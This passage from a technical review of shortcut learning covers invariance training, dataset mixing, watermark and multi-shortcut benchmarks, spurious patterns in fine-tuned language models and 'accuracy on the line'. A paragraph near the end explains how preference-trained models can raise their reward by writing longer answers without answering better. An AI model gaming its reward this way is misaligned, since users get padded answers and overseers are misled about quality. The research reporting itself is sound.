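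| Mechanism and task | Similar data: ordinary | Similar data: IRM | Reversed: ordinary | Reversed: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, book reviews | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label, news | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label, plots | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Common cause, book reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Common cause, news | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Common cause, plots | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
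| Selection, book reviews | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection, news | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection, plots | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM was between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training when the shortcut was reversed, and between 2.2 and 11.7 points less accurate on data similar to the training data. A developer who chose the method with the higher accuracy on similar data would have picked ordinary training in all nine comparisons.

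Grunenwald and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 100 after comparing four values on data with the shortcut reversed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rejected this kind of selection for benchmarking. It probably matters little here for the label and selection mechanisms, because all four values beat ordinary training by a wide margin at 20% label noise.

The common-cause results are less certain. In the search over penalty weights, which averaged results across different shortcut strengths, ordinary training beat IRM on all three tasks at every weight and noise level. For news with 20% label noise, ordinary training scored 81.4% and IRM with the chosen weight scored 77.0%. Grunenwald and colleagues nevertheless write that IRM was consistently ahead, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

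They also varied how much the shortcut's strength differed between the two training environments. For the label and selection mechanisms, they kept the average at 85%, so a gap of 20 points meant strengths of 75% and 95%. With no gap, IRM behaves like ordinary training. IRM often started discarding the shortcut with only a small gap, and its accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. Zhang and colleagues also got better results from a wider gap when they added noise correlated with the label to patients' admission weights. But ordinary training improved just as much, and the AUC of both methods rose from about 0.39 to 0.56.

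Label noise strongly affected the comparison. With 20% noise, the content of a book review can agree with at most about 80% of the training labels, and the inserted word agrees with the same share on average. As noise rose from zero to 25%, ordinary training's accuracy on reversed book reviews fell from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRM's stayed between 67% and 68%. On news, ordinary training was more accurate without label noise, at 80.7% against 73.3%, and IRM did better only after the researchers added noise.

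### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues next used a correlation between gender and profession that already existed in their data. Bias in Bios is a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, each labelled with a profession and a gender. The researchers formed ten pairs of professions, each with one more typical of men and one more typical of women, such as physician and nurse. A person's gender matched the profession's majority gender for 99% of people in one training environment, 80% in the other and 0% in the test environment. The researchers labelled 25% of the training examples with the wrong profession.

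Average test accuracy was 43.35% with ordinary training and 78.78% with IRM, and IRM was more accurate on every pair. The gain was largest when the biographies of the two professions were similar. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five least similar. But IRM was only 47.1% accurate at telling attorneys from paralegals, which is slightly worse than guessing. The correlation was natural, but the researchers had resampled the biographies to create environments that exposed it.

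The last experiment used a shortcut that carried some meaning of its own. The researchers replaced actors' names in 5% of the film reviews used for training. In one environment, Morgan Freeman's name always went into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones. In the other, the names followed this pattern 85% of the time. They tested each review unchanged, with the name that agreed with its label, and with the name that contradicted it.

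| Method | Unchanged | Agreeing name | Contradicting name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, penalty weight 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

IRM relied less on the names but was less accurate on unchanged reviews. Its average accuracy over the three versions was 70.4%, against 73.9% for ordinary training. With a penalty weight of 10, its average was 74.5%, slightly above ordinary training. Contradicting names still lowered its accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for ordinary training.

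With a weight of 100, the average drop was only 4.9 points because Freeman's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points, while Sandler's name raised accuracy on positive reviews by 5.1 points. The model had started to treat Sandler's name as a sign of a good review. The best weight also depended on how common the names were. When they appeared in 25% of reviews, a weight of 50 gave better average accuracy than ordinary training and cut the drop from 29.1 to 11.5 points.

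### Why the results differ

One explanation is that Grunenwald and colleagues built environments in which a known shortcut varied, while most benchmarks use whatever divisions the data came with, and a shortcut may be equally strong in all of them. However, Dranker and colleagues also built their environments around known shortcuts, and the gains were still small. Grunenwald and colleagues cite that study as finding little benefit when genres of text served as environments, but its environments were not genres.

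To do this for natural language inference, they first trained a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair. If it confidently gave the right label, they counted the pair as fitting the shortcut, and if it was confidently wrong, as contradicting it. They then mixed the pairs so that 70% of the shortcut-related examples fitted the shortcut in one environment and 90% in the other. After fine-tuning BERT on about 305,000 pairs, they compared accuracy on new ones:

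| Method | Fits the shortcut | Contradicts it | Unrelated to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.4% | 62.6% | 84.5% |
| IRM | 91.4% | 65.1% | 82.6% |

The 2.5-point gain on contradicting pairs is about the size of the variation between IRM runs. Human annotators disagreed more often about these pairs, so part of the remaining error may arise because the pairs are harder to label. A similar experiment with word overlap gave a gain of 1.5 points, but IRM did worse than ordinary training on HANS, the word-overlap challenge set described earlier.

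Zhang and colleagues also found no benefit from IRM in one experiment where they varied a shortcut and reversed it in the test region. They removed some intensive care patients so that death was much more common among men in the training regions but among women in the test region. The models did not receive the patients' sex directly. Ordinary training had an AUC of 0.766 and IRM had 0.760. IRM therefore needs more than environments that expose the shortcut.

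The shortcut's strength relative to the true features also matters. When Dranker and colleagues put artificial tags in front of sentences, the tags matched the label 80% of the time on average, but a model could reach about 90% accuracy from the sentences alone. A model trained the ordinary way therefore relied only partly on the tags. It still scored 79.2% when every tag was wrong, compared with 83.5% for IRM and 88.9% for a model trained without tags. IRM had much less room to improve on ordinary training here than in Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments, where label noise made the text less predictive of the label. Dranker and colleagues found that IRM did best when the shortcut was strong and common and the training set was large. With less data, some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy.

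**Frozen and fully trained networks.** A linear classifier on frozen features cannot fit thousands of randomly mislabelled examples, so its training loss stays high enough for IRM's penalty to have an effect. A large, fully trained network can fit nearly every example, which makes the penalty tiny whichever features the network uses. For example, if every training margin is 10, the derivative in the penalty is about 0.0005 in size. The penalty is the square of this derivative, so with a weight of 100 it adds 0.00002 to the loss. This could explain part of the difference. Grunenwald and colleagues name the frozen model as a limitation of their study, but they did not repeat the experiments with fine-tuning, so the size of the effect is unknown.

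Galstyan and colleagues provide a way to separate problems in the features from problems in the final classifier. They measure four error rates:

1. the model's error in the training environments;
2. the test error of the best linear classifier that someone could fit to the model's features using labelled test data;
3. the test error of the best single classifier for the training and test environments together;
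4. the model's actual test error.

The first error measures how badly the model fits its training data. The increase from the first to the second measures how much information the features lack in the test environment. The increase from the second to the third arises because the training and test environments need different classifiers, and the increase from the third to the fourth because training did not find the classifier that would have worked in both. If the four errors were 2%, 10%, 12% and 30%, the features would account for 8 points of the test error and the choice of classifier for 18.

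On coloured digits, most methods learned features that separated the classes in every environment, but a classifier fitted to the training environments failed in the new one. On the tumour images, the largest part of the error usually came from the features. As training made the hospitals harder to tell apart, the features sometimes became worse at separating tumours from healthy tissue at new hospitals. Galstyan and colleagues do not know whether one change caused the other.

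They then replaced the trained features with frozen ones from a network that had learned from unlabelled photographs. Ordinary training's error at the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, or 7.0% without weight decay. With the same frozen features, IRM's error was 8.1%. The best single classifier they could fit to data from all the hospitals had an error of 6.2%, so any training method had little room to improve. The two networks differed in design and pre-training, so freezing may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the experiment shows that using a frozen model does not by itself give IRM an advantage.

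**Reversed shortcuts and mild shifts.** Grunenwald and colleagues tested the extreme case in which the shortcut always pointed the wrong way. For book reviews with words inserted by label, IRM lost 5.6 points on similar data and gained 55.5 on reversed data. If a model meets a mixture of the two, IRM has the higher average accuracy only when the reversed share is above

5.6 / (5.6 + 55.5) = 9%

Across the nine comparisons, this threshold ranges from 4% to 36%. Ordinary training can therefore outperform IRM on a benchmark with a milder shift, even if IRM has reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut.

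### Rebalancing as an alternative

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares several remedies, but not IRM, on images with a known shortcut. In one experiment, networks had to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays. The patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images and 5% of the reversed test images. With ordinary training, the network had an AUC of 0.46 on the reversed test. Showing it the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often raised this to 0.84. Adversarial training reached 0.64, and the best methods that separated information about sex from information about the diagnosis inside the network reached 0.85.

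After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the part of the network meant for the diagnosis with 67% accuracy, compared with 85% after ordinary training. Adding a penalty on statistical dependence between the two parts of the network lowered that accuracy to 54%, close to guessing, but raised the AUC by only 0.01. Rebalancing requires the shortcut to be recorded for every training image, whereas IRM requires only the environment each image came from.

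The benefits again depended on the strength of the correlation. On handwritten digits, where the shortcut was line thickness, no remedy helped substantially when thickness matched the label in 85% or fewer of the training images. When it matched in 98%, the best remedies raised the AUC in the reversed test by 0.25 to 0.30.

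## Shortcuts in large models trained on mixed data

Developers of the largest models usually can't use rebalancing or invariance training, because nobody has labeled the shortcuts or environments in billions of web images and pages of text. They rely on the variety of the data instead.

A very large mixture of data contains many more counterexamples to a shortcut than a small dataset does. Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer for one image in 100,000. A dataset of 10,000 images would probably contain no counterexamples, while a dataset of 400 million would contain about 4,000. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, pre-trained language models learned from a few hundred counterexamples. But the proportion of counterexamples is the same in both datasets, so the shortcut predicts the label equally well on average.

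The boundaries between datasets also become less clear. A model trained on data from four hospitals can learn each hospital's disease rate, but a web crawl draws on so many sites that most supply only a small share of the data. Images from different sites can still share a camera model, a file format or a watermark, and any of these can correlate with what the images show. If a pattern holds across most of the web, adding more web data will not dilute it. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller dataset, which can introduce its own shortcuts.

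### Mixing image and caption sources

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training on more data sources makes a model more robust. The researchers trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class. The six sources included Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and LAION, a collection of captioned images from across the web. The researchers compared each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with its accuracy on harder images of the same kinds of object.

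No data source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the most robust models for objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues plotted accuracy on the harder images against accuracy on ImageNet, and models trained on the same source fell on a line. More training moved a model along its line but not off it. Models trained on equal amounts of Flickr and LAION data fell on a line between those of the two sources, whether the total was 15 million examples or 30 million.

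They proved a version of this result for linear classifiers with two classes. The line has the form

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on harder images) = slope × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on standard images)

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. Suppose the slope is 0.5 for one source and 0.8 for another. Models with 84% accuracy on the standard images would then score 69% and 79% on the harder ones. The slope for a mixture always lies between the slopes of its sources, so mixing improves on the worse source but loses some of the better one's robustness. In the earlier dilution example, the pooled classifier's reliance on the shortcut was likewise in between.

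Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each source separately and taking more data from the better ones. Their training sets were small compared with the 400 million examples used to train the original CLIP, although earlier studies had found that models trained on 1% of a dataset fall on the same line as models trained on all of it. The experiments also measured accuracy on unusual images, and this accuracy can drop for reasons other than shortcuts.

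### A watermark shared across the web

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, traced a shortcut into web-scale data. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of its validation pictures of cartons do. A standard network classified 48% of those validation pictures correctly, compared with 76% of pictures overall.

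To test for the shortcut, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a transparent watermark on every picture. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when they added the watermark.

| Network | Training images | All classes | Cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 |
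| ViT-L, a larger network | ImageNet | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP with ViT-L | 400 million from LAION | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP with ViT-H, larger still | 2 billion from LAION | −3.6 | +16 |

The CLIP models were not trained on ImageNet's labels, but Li and colleagues found watermarked carton pictures in LAION too. The correlation appears to come from how carton sellers present their products online, so a larger crawl would contain more examples of it.

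The effect on CLIP was modest. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a 12-point gain on cartons is six pictures. Across all classes, the average probability that the smaller CLIP model gave to "carton" rose by 0.03 percentage points, too little to explain a 4.9-point loss of accuracy. The watermark may have caused most of that loss by covering part of the picture. The two ViT-L networks lost similar amounts overall, so the main benefit of web-scale training was the smaller gain on cartons.

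### Several shortcuts at once

A web-scale dataset can contain many shortcuts, and most remedies target one. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two shortcuts together. Each picture shows a car with an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, against a city or country background. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of the pictures. Both match in 90.25%, and neither does in 0.25%.

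Ordinary training gave 97.6% accuracy at these proportions. The table shows how many percentage points each method lost, from its accuracy at the training proportions, when one or both shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

| Method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Group DRO, background recorded | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
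| Group DRO, object recorded | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both recorded | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

CutMix is a general-purpose augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. It reduced the loss from one shortcut but increased the loss from the other, as Group DRO did when only one shortcut was recorded. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

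The loss can be larger even if the network doesn't rely more on the second shortcut. Each shortcut has log-odds of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Suppose the car itself contributes 2 towards the right answer. If only the object misleads, the background cancels it out, so the total is 2 and the network is right. If training removes the background's influence but leaves the object's weight unchanged, the total for the same picture is 2 − 2.94 = −0.94, and the network is wrong.

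The results when both shortcuts mislead help distinguish the two explanations. Group DRO with one recorded shortcut reduced the loss in that case, so it may only have removed the compensation. CutMix increased the loss, which suggests that the network relied more on the background. Either way, a developer who corrects only the known shortcut may get a model that does worse when the other one misleads.

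Some methods try to infer shortcuts from the mistakes a network makes early in training. On UrbanCars, the network learned the background first and the object later. One such method, EIIL, lost 4.2 points from a misleading background and 24.7 from a misleading object when it used a network trained for one pass through the data. With a network trained for two passes, it lost 21.5 points from the background and 6.8 from the object.

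Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final classifier for each kind of altered picture, such as pictures with swapped backgrounds. Another classifier detects which kind of change a new picture contains and weights the final classifiers accordingly. The method needs no shortcut labels, but the developer has to know which kinds of shortcut to alter.

Large pre-trained models showed a similar trade-off on ImageNet. One network pre-trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images lost 19.8 points on artworks and other renditions, while the same type of network trained on ImageNet alone lost 50.4. But the pre-trained network lost more from mismatched backgrounds, 10.4 points compared with 5.4.

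### What newer vision models show

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found a case where reducing one shortcut also reduced others. They studied traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. In LAION, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

The researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION, with weak, natural and strong correlations between camera settings and subject matter, and trained CLIP models on each. To measure how far the camera interfered with recognition, they had each model find a picture of the same thing taken with a different type of camera. They compared its accuracy when the wrong options came from the same type of camera as the original picture with its accuracy when those options came from another type. This difference was consistently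 larger for models trained on the strongly correlated set.

In another experiment, Stojnić and colleagues gave each ImageNet class its own compression setting. The more strongly class and compression were correlated, the better the network's features also revealed resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated. Training existing models to hide compression settings likewise made them less sensitive to other traces. Stojnić and colleagues note that this contradicts the Whac-A-Mole result. The results likely differ because these traces all depend on fine pixel detail, so one change can suppress several of them, whereas shortcuts such as a background and a cow have little in common.

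More pre-training can also weaken a shortcut. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that DINOv2, a model pre-trained on unlabelled images, still used coarse image patterns as shortcuts, though much less than a network trained from scratch. Its successor DINOv3, which has ten times as many parameters, largely avoided them. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models better resisted spurious visual cues, but that CLIP did worse than standard linear classifiers when a picture contained misleading text. *SwordBench* (2026) suggests that models trained on captions learn to attend to written words, while DINOv2 does not.

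Some errors in unusual settings have causes other than shortcuts. CLIP models are less accurate on CounterAnimals photographs of animals against uncommon backgrounds, and researchers had blamed the backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that isolating the animal from its background hardly changed the accuracy gap for some models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of the errors to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar animals.

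Models that answer questions about pictures also remain vulnerable to shortcuts. Yang and colleagues, whose collection of 124 shortcuts appeared in an earlier experiment, tested 15 such models. OpenAI's o3 was right on 29.0% of real pictures with misleading features and 85.5% of ordinary ones. This gap overstates the problem, because the researchers had chosen the misleading pictures from those another model got wrong. On artificial pictures with the same misleading features, o3 scored 50.0%. Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the real misleading pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%.

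Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, avoided this selection problem by editing pictures. They erased an object, left the things that usually appear with it, and asked 40 open models whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated object that was also absent. A model's reliance on context is its error rate on the first question minus its error rate on the second. They predict its error on new data as

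error on ordinary questions + reliance × share of misleading questions

Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 40 points, while model B has 10% and 15 points. A is better if fewer than 20% of the questions are misleading, and B is better above that. When 80% of test questions were misleading, choosing models by this formula instead of by ordinary error reduced the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two image collections, but did not help on a third.

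A model's reliance on one cue was also a weak predictor of its reliance on another. Across 18 models, the correlation between reliance on context and reliance on text in the image was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.76 to 0.20. A developer who tests for only one shortcut therefore cannot assume that the model avoids the others.

### Narrow data in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a shortcut that the broader training data did not. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) gives an example from VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about videos. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". Training data from the same generator has the same regularities, and fine-tuning on it raised a model's score by 20.4 points when the model was given the videos and by 18.8 points when it wasn't.

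Language models can use the grammar of a sentence as a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, so the pattern revealed the subject area, much as the camera position revealed the task in the robot datasets. The paper then tested the models on facts of one kind written in the pattern of another.

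The largest model (13 billion parameters) was right 94% of the time with the usual pattern and 40% with the wrong one. The smallest (1 billion) was right 93% and 42% of the time, so using a larger model did not solve the problem. Replacing key words with their opposites hardly reduced accuracy as long as the pattern stayed the same.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy was 69% with reworded versions of some instructions and 36% with reworded versions of others. But the researchers had grouped the instructions by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording, so a model that found some instructions harder would show a similar gap. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they do not know what data the model was trained on. They also found that sentence patterns could affect whether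 a model refused a harmful request.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of fine-tuning on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. The researchers put a spurious pattern into 10% or 90% of the training data and tested the models on more varied questions.

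| Task and pattern in the good answers | Supervised, 10% and 90% | DPO, 10% and 90% | KTO, 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, contains a certain word | 55.1% and 56.7% | 77.5% and 78.1% | 80.2% and 80.7% |
| Maths, result is between 1 and 5 | 53.8% and 64.3% | 78.7% and 77.9% | 80.0% and 75.1% |
| Questions on a document, contains a date | 39.9% and 42.3% | 31.1% and 30.2% | 30.4% and 31.7% |
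| Questions on a document, says "no answer" | 46.5% and 10.8% | 30.9% and 28.4% | 30.7% and 20.0% |

An unnecessary word or date made little difference to accuracy, but the models may still have learned the pattern, since an answer with an extra date can still be correct. Training mostly on "no answer" reduced accuracy much more, especially with supervised fine-tuning.

The comparison between methods is uncertain because the training settings differed. Supervised fine-tuning used three passes through the data, while the other methods used one, and its learning rate was four to seven times as high. The results for DPO and KTO may have changed less between 10% and 90% partly because these methods altered the models less overall.

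Learning from preferences can also introduce a shortcut, because the people who compare answers may favor irrelevant features such as length. Many developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then train the language model to earn high rewards. The reward model usually treats the log-odds that a person prefers one answer as the difference between the two rewards. Suppose that, among answers of equal quality, people choose one that is 100 words longer 60% of the time. The extra 100 words then add log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to the reward. If the reward grows linearly with length, an answer that is 1,000 words longer gains 4.1, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 98% of the time, even if nobody compared answers that different in length.

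If people comparing answers tend to prefer longer ones, a language model can raise its reward by writing more without answering better. Shuieh and colleagues cite earlier findings that preference training sometimes taught models only to write longer answers. DPO has no separate reward model, but it learns from the same comparisons. Collecting more comparisons would not remove the problem if most people share this preference, and the same applies to features of style such as a confident tone.

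### Recognizing a dataset inside a mixture

The keyword associations that Gobeajă and colleagues found in pooled classifiers can also show which datasets a model was trained on. The strength of an association is how closely the classifier's internal representation of a keyword matches its weights for a label. To test whether a dataset was in the training mixture, the researchers compared the classifier's associations with those of a classifier trained only on that dataset. A high correlation counts as evidence that the dataset was included.

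The experiments used mixtures of four emotion datasets, three datasets for identifying a writer's native language, and five topic clusters from one collection of medical abstracts. The score distinguished mixtures with a given dataset from those without it, with an AUC of 0.980 for emotion, 0.911 for native language and 0.951 for the medical clusters. A random half of an emotion dataset produced much the same associations as the whole, so the method seems to detect the dataset's general patterns more than individual examples.

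These traces of each dataset are not necessarily shortcuts. A dataset might strengthen the link between "grateful" and happiness, which would also be useful on other data. Gobeajă and colleagues did not test which associations were non-causal. Their models had only 14 million parameters, and each dataset made up between 8% and 59% of its mixture, far more than most sources contribute to a web crawl.

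Part of the match may also come from the keyword lists. The researchers extracted a separate list from each classifier's training text and set the associations of any missing keyword to zero. Two classifiers trained on overlapping text would therefore share some zeros, regardless of what they had learned. Using one fixed list for every classifier, with no zeros for missing words, would show how much of the match comes from the classifiers.

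## Why success across datasets does not show that a model uses causal features

A model can do well on every dataset a developer has and still rely on a shortcut, because the shortcut may work in all of them. No method that only compares datasets can rule this out.

Suppose that in every dataset, a true feature agrees with a binary label 80% of the time, a shortcut agrees with it 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The best weights for the two features are then log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in every dataset. Both features are therefore invariant, and a model that uses them together with these weights satisfies IRM's constraint. This model also has the lowest loss in every dataset, so ordinary training and V-REx select it, as does Group DRO with one group per dataset. Its prediction matches the shortcut whenever the features disagree, so it scores 90% on any dataset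 the developer holds out.

Nothing in the data shows which feature is the true one. If the 90% feature were the true one and the 80% feature the shortcut, every frequency, loss and gradient would be the same, so a method that uses only the datasets would train the same model. Now suppose the shortcut reverses in a new dataset, so that it is wrong as often as it used to be right. The table gives the accuracy of two rules on that new dataset.

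| Rule | If the 80% feature is the true one | If the 90% feature is the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the 90% feature | 10% | 90% |
| Follow the 80% feature | 80% | 20% |

Each rule does well in one case and badly in the other, although the training data are identical in both. More datasets of the same kind would not help, because the theorems about the number of environments needed for invariance training assume that the shortcut varies between environments. To choose between the rules, a developer needs information from outside the data, such as how people produced the labels.

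### An artefact that two language datasets share

The two main datasets for natural language inference, SNLI and MNLI, share shortcuts of this kind. For both, crowdworkers read a first sentence and wrote a second one for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the second sentences alone. On both datasets, it did much better than always guessing the most frequent label, even though nobody can do the task as intended without the first sentence.

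They then called a test example "easy" if this classifier got it right and "hard" if it didn't, and tested models that read both sentences. The table includes DIIN, the best of these models. MNLI has two test sets, one with the same kinds of text as its training data and one with other kinds.

| Test set | Most frequent label | Second sentence only | DIIN, all | DIIN, easy | DIIN, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
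| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| MNLI, familiar kinds of text | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 86.8% | 64.4% |

DIIN's loss of only half a point on the unfamiliar kinds of text may not reflect good generalization, because the shortcuts had carried over too. The classifier that saw only the second sentence lost only 1.6 points. The gap of more than 20 points between easy and hard examples was about the same in both MNLI test sets, though some of that gap may arise because the hard examples are harder in other ways.

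SNLI and MNLI share several of these clues. In both, the negation words described earlier point to a contradiction. In SNLI, the first sentence contains every word of the second in 8.8% of the pairs where the second follows from the first, but in only 0.2% of the other pairs. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of pairs with this property are labeled "follows". Gururangan and colleagues found a similar trend in MNLI, and this is the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests.

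They suggest that the workers used quick strategies, such as replacing "dog" with "animal" or adding a purpose to an action. The example in SNLI's instructions used both strategies, which probably encouraged workers to do the same. Pooling datasets that people wrote under similar instructions will not make these strategies less common. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites a comparison of ten inference datasets in which models that saw only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most common label on six.

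### Accuracy on the line

A shortcut can also become weaker in a new dataset but still be reliable enough that using it does no harm. This matters for interpreting a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues found across more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained models on one dataset, tested each on new data from the same source and on data from elsewhere, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. They converted accuracies into standard deviations, as in the earlier comparison of image and caption sources.

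In plots of out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, the models usually fell close to a rising line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on a recreated version of its test set, in-distribution accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy. For 162 models of satellite images, tested on later years, the figure was 98.4%. On several of the datasets, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of data moved it along the line but not off it. In one exception, models that were 95% accurate on tumour images from the training hospitals ranged in accuracy at a new hospital from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95%.

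Models that are more accurate in-distribution also tend to be more accurate out-of-distribution, and many researchers take this as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. If the most accurate models were ahead because of shortcuts, they should fall behind when the data change. The broadest support comes from *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), which covers over 31,000 fine-tuned models and 172 pairs of datasets. In-distribution accuracy was the best predictor of out-of-distribution accuracy, and the paper reports no case where more accurate models did worse on new data because they relied on spurious features.

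However, the same line appears if a shortcut still works fairly well in the new dataset. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the shift is small, a model that uses spurious correlations may still outperform one that doesn't.

For example, suppose a true feature has mean +1 or −1, depending on the label, and variance 1. A shortcut has the same means but a variance of 0.25 in training, and the noise in the two features is independent. The earlier formula, twice the mean divided by the variance, gives best weights of 2 for the true feature and 8 for the shortcut. The table compares a model that uses both features with one that uses only the true feature.

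| New dataset | Both features | True feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 99% | 84% |
| Shortcut's variance is 1 | 89% | 84% |
| Shortcut's variance is 4 | 73% | 84% |
| Shortcut's means are reversed | 9% | 84% |

In the second row the shortcut is four times as noisy as before, but the model that relies on it still performs better. Its advantage disappears only when the noise variance reaches 1.5, six times the training value. A developer whose new dataset matched the second row would see accuracy on the line and choose the model that fails in the last row.

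*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a new dataset reveals that a model relies on spurious features. One condition, stated in the group's earlier paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the non-causal correlation must either reverse or become sufficiently noisy compared with its signal. The third and fourth rows of the table meet this condition, but the second does not. When a dataset meets it, the strong positive correlation between the two accuracies disappears.

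Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if it is supposed to test for spurious correlations but doesn't shift them in a harmful way. They examined leading datasets, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show accuracy on the line. This would help explain why invariance training so rarely beats ordinary training on these datasets. *OoD Bench* (2022) similarly distinguishes datasets that contain new kinds of input from datasets where a correlation changes, and reports that most earlier research concentrated on the first kind.

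The argument undermines these benchmarks as evidence that models avoid shortcuts, but it does not show that the models use any. A dataset with no harmful shortcuts would also produce a rising line. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers have to look for cases where a shortcut fails.

### Subsets where better models do worse

One place to look for shortcuts is within the new dataset. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays that had learned to rely on chest tubes. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung after diagnosing it, so the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube.

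Suppose a second hospital has 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, 800 of them already treated with a chest tube. Model A relies on the tube and detects 95% of the treated cases and 40% of the untreated ones. Model B relies on the lung's appearance and detects 80% of the treated cases and 70% of the untreated ones. A finds 840 cases and B finds 780, but A misses 120 of the 200 untreated patients and B misses 60. If the first hospital has the same mix of patients, A finds more cases at both hospitals.

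Here the tube identifies the subset, but often nobody has recorded the feature that matters. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect that needs no such record:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training data, and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
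2. Record which examples in the out-of-distribution test set each model gets right.
3. Choose a number S, and search for the S examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy across the models.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that the search did not use.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The search therefore gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize

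corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

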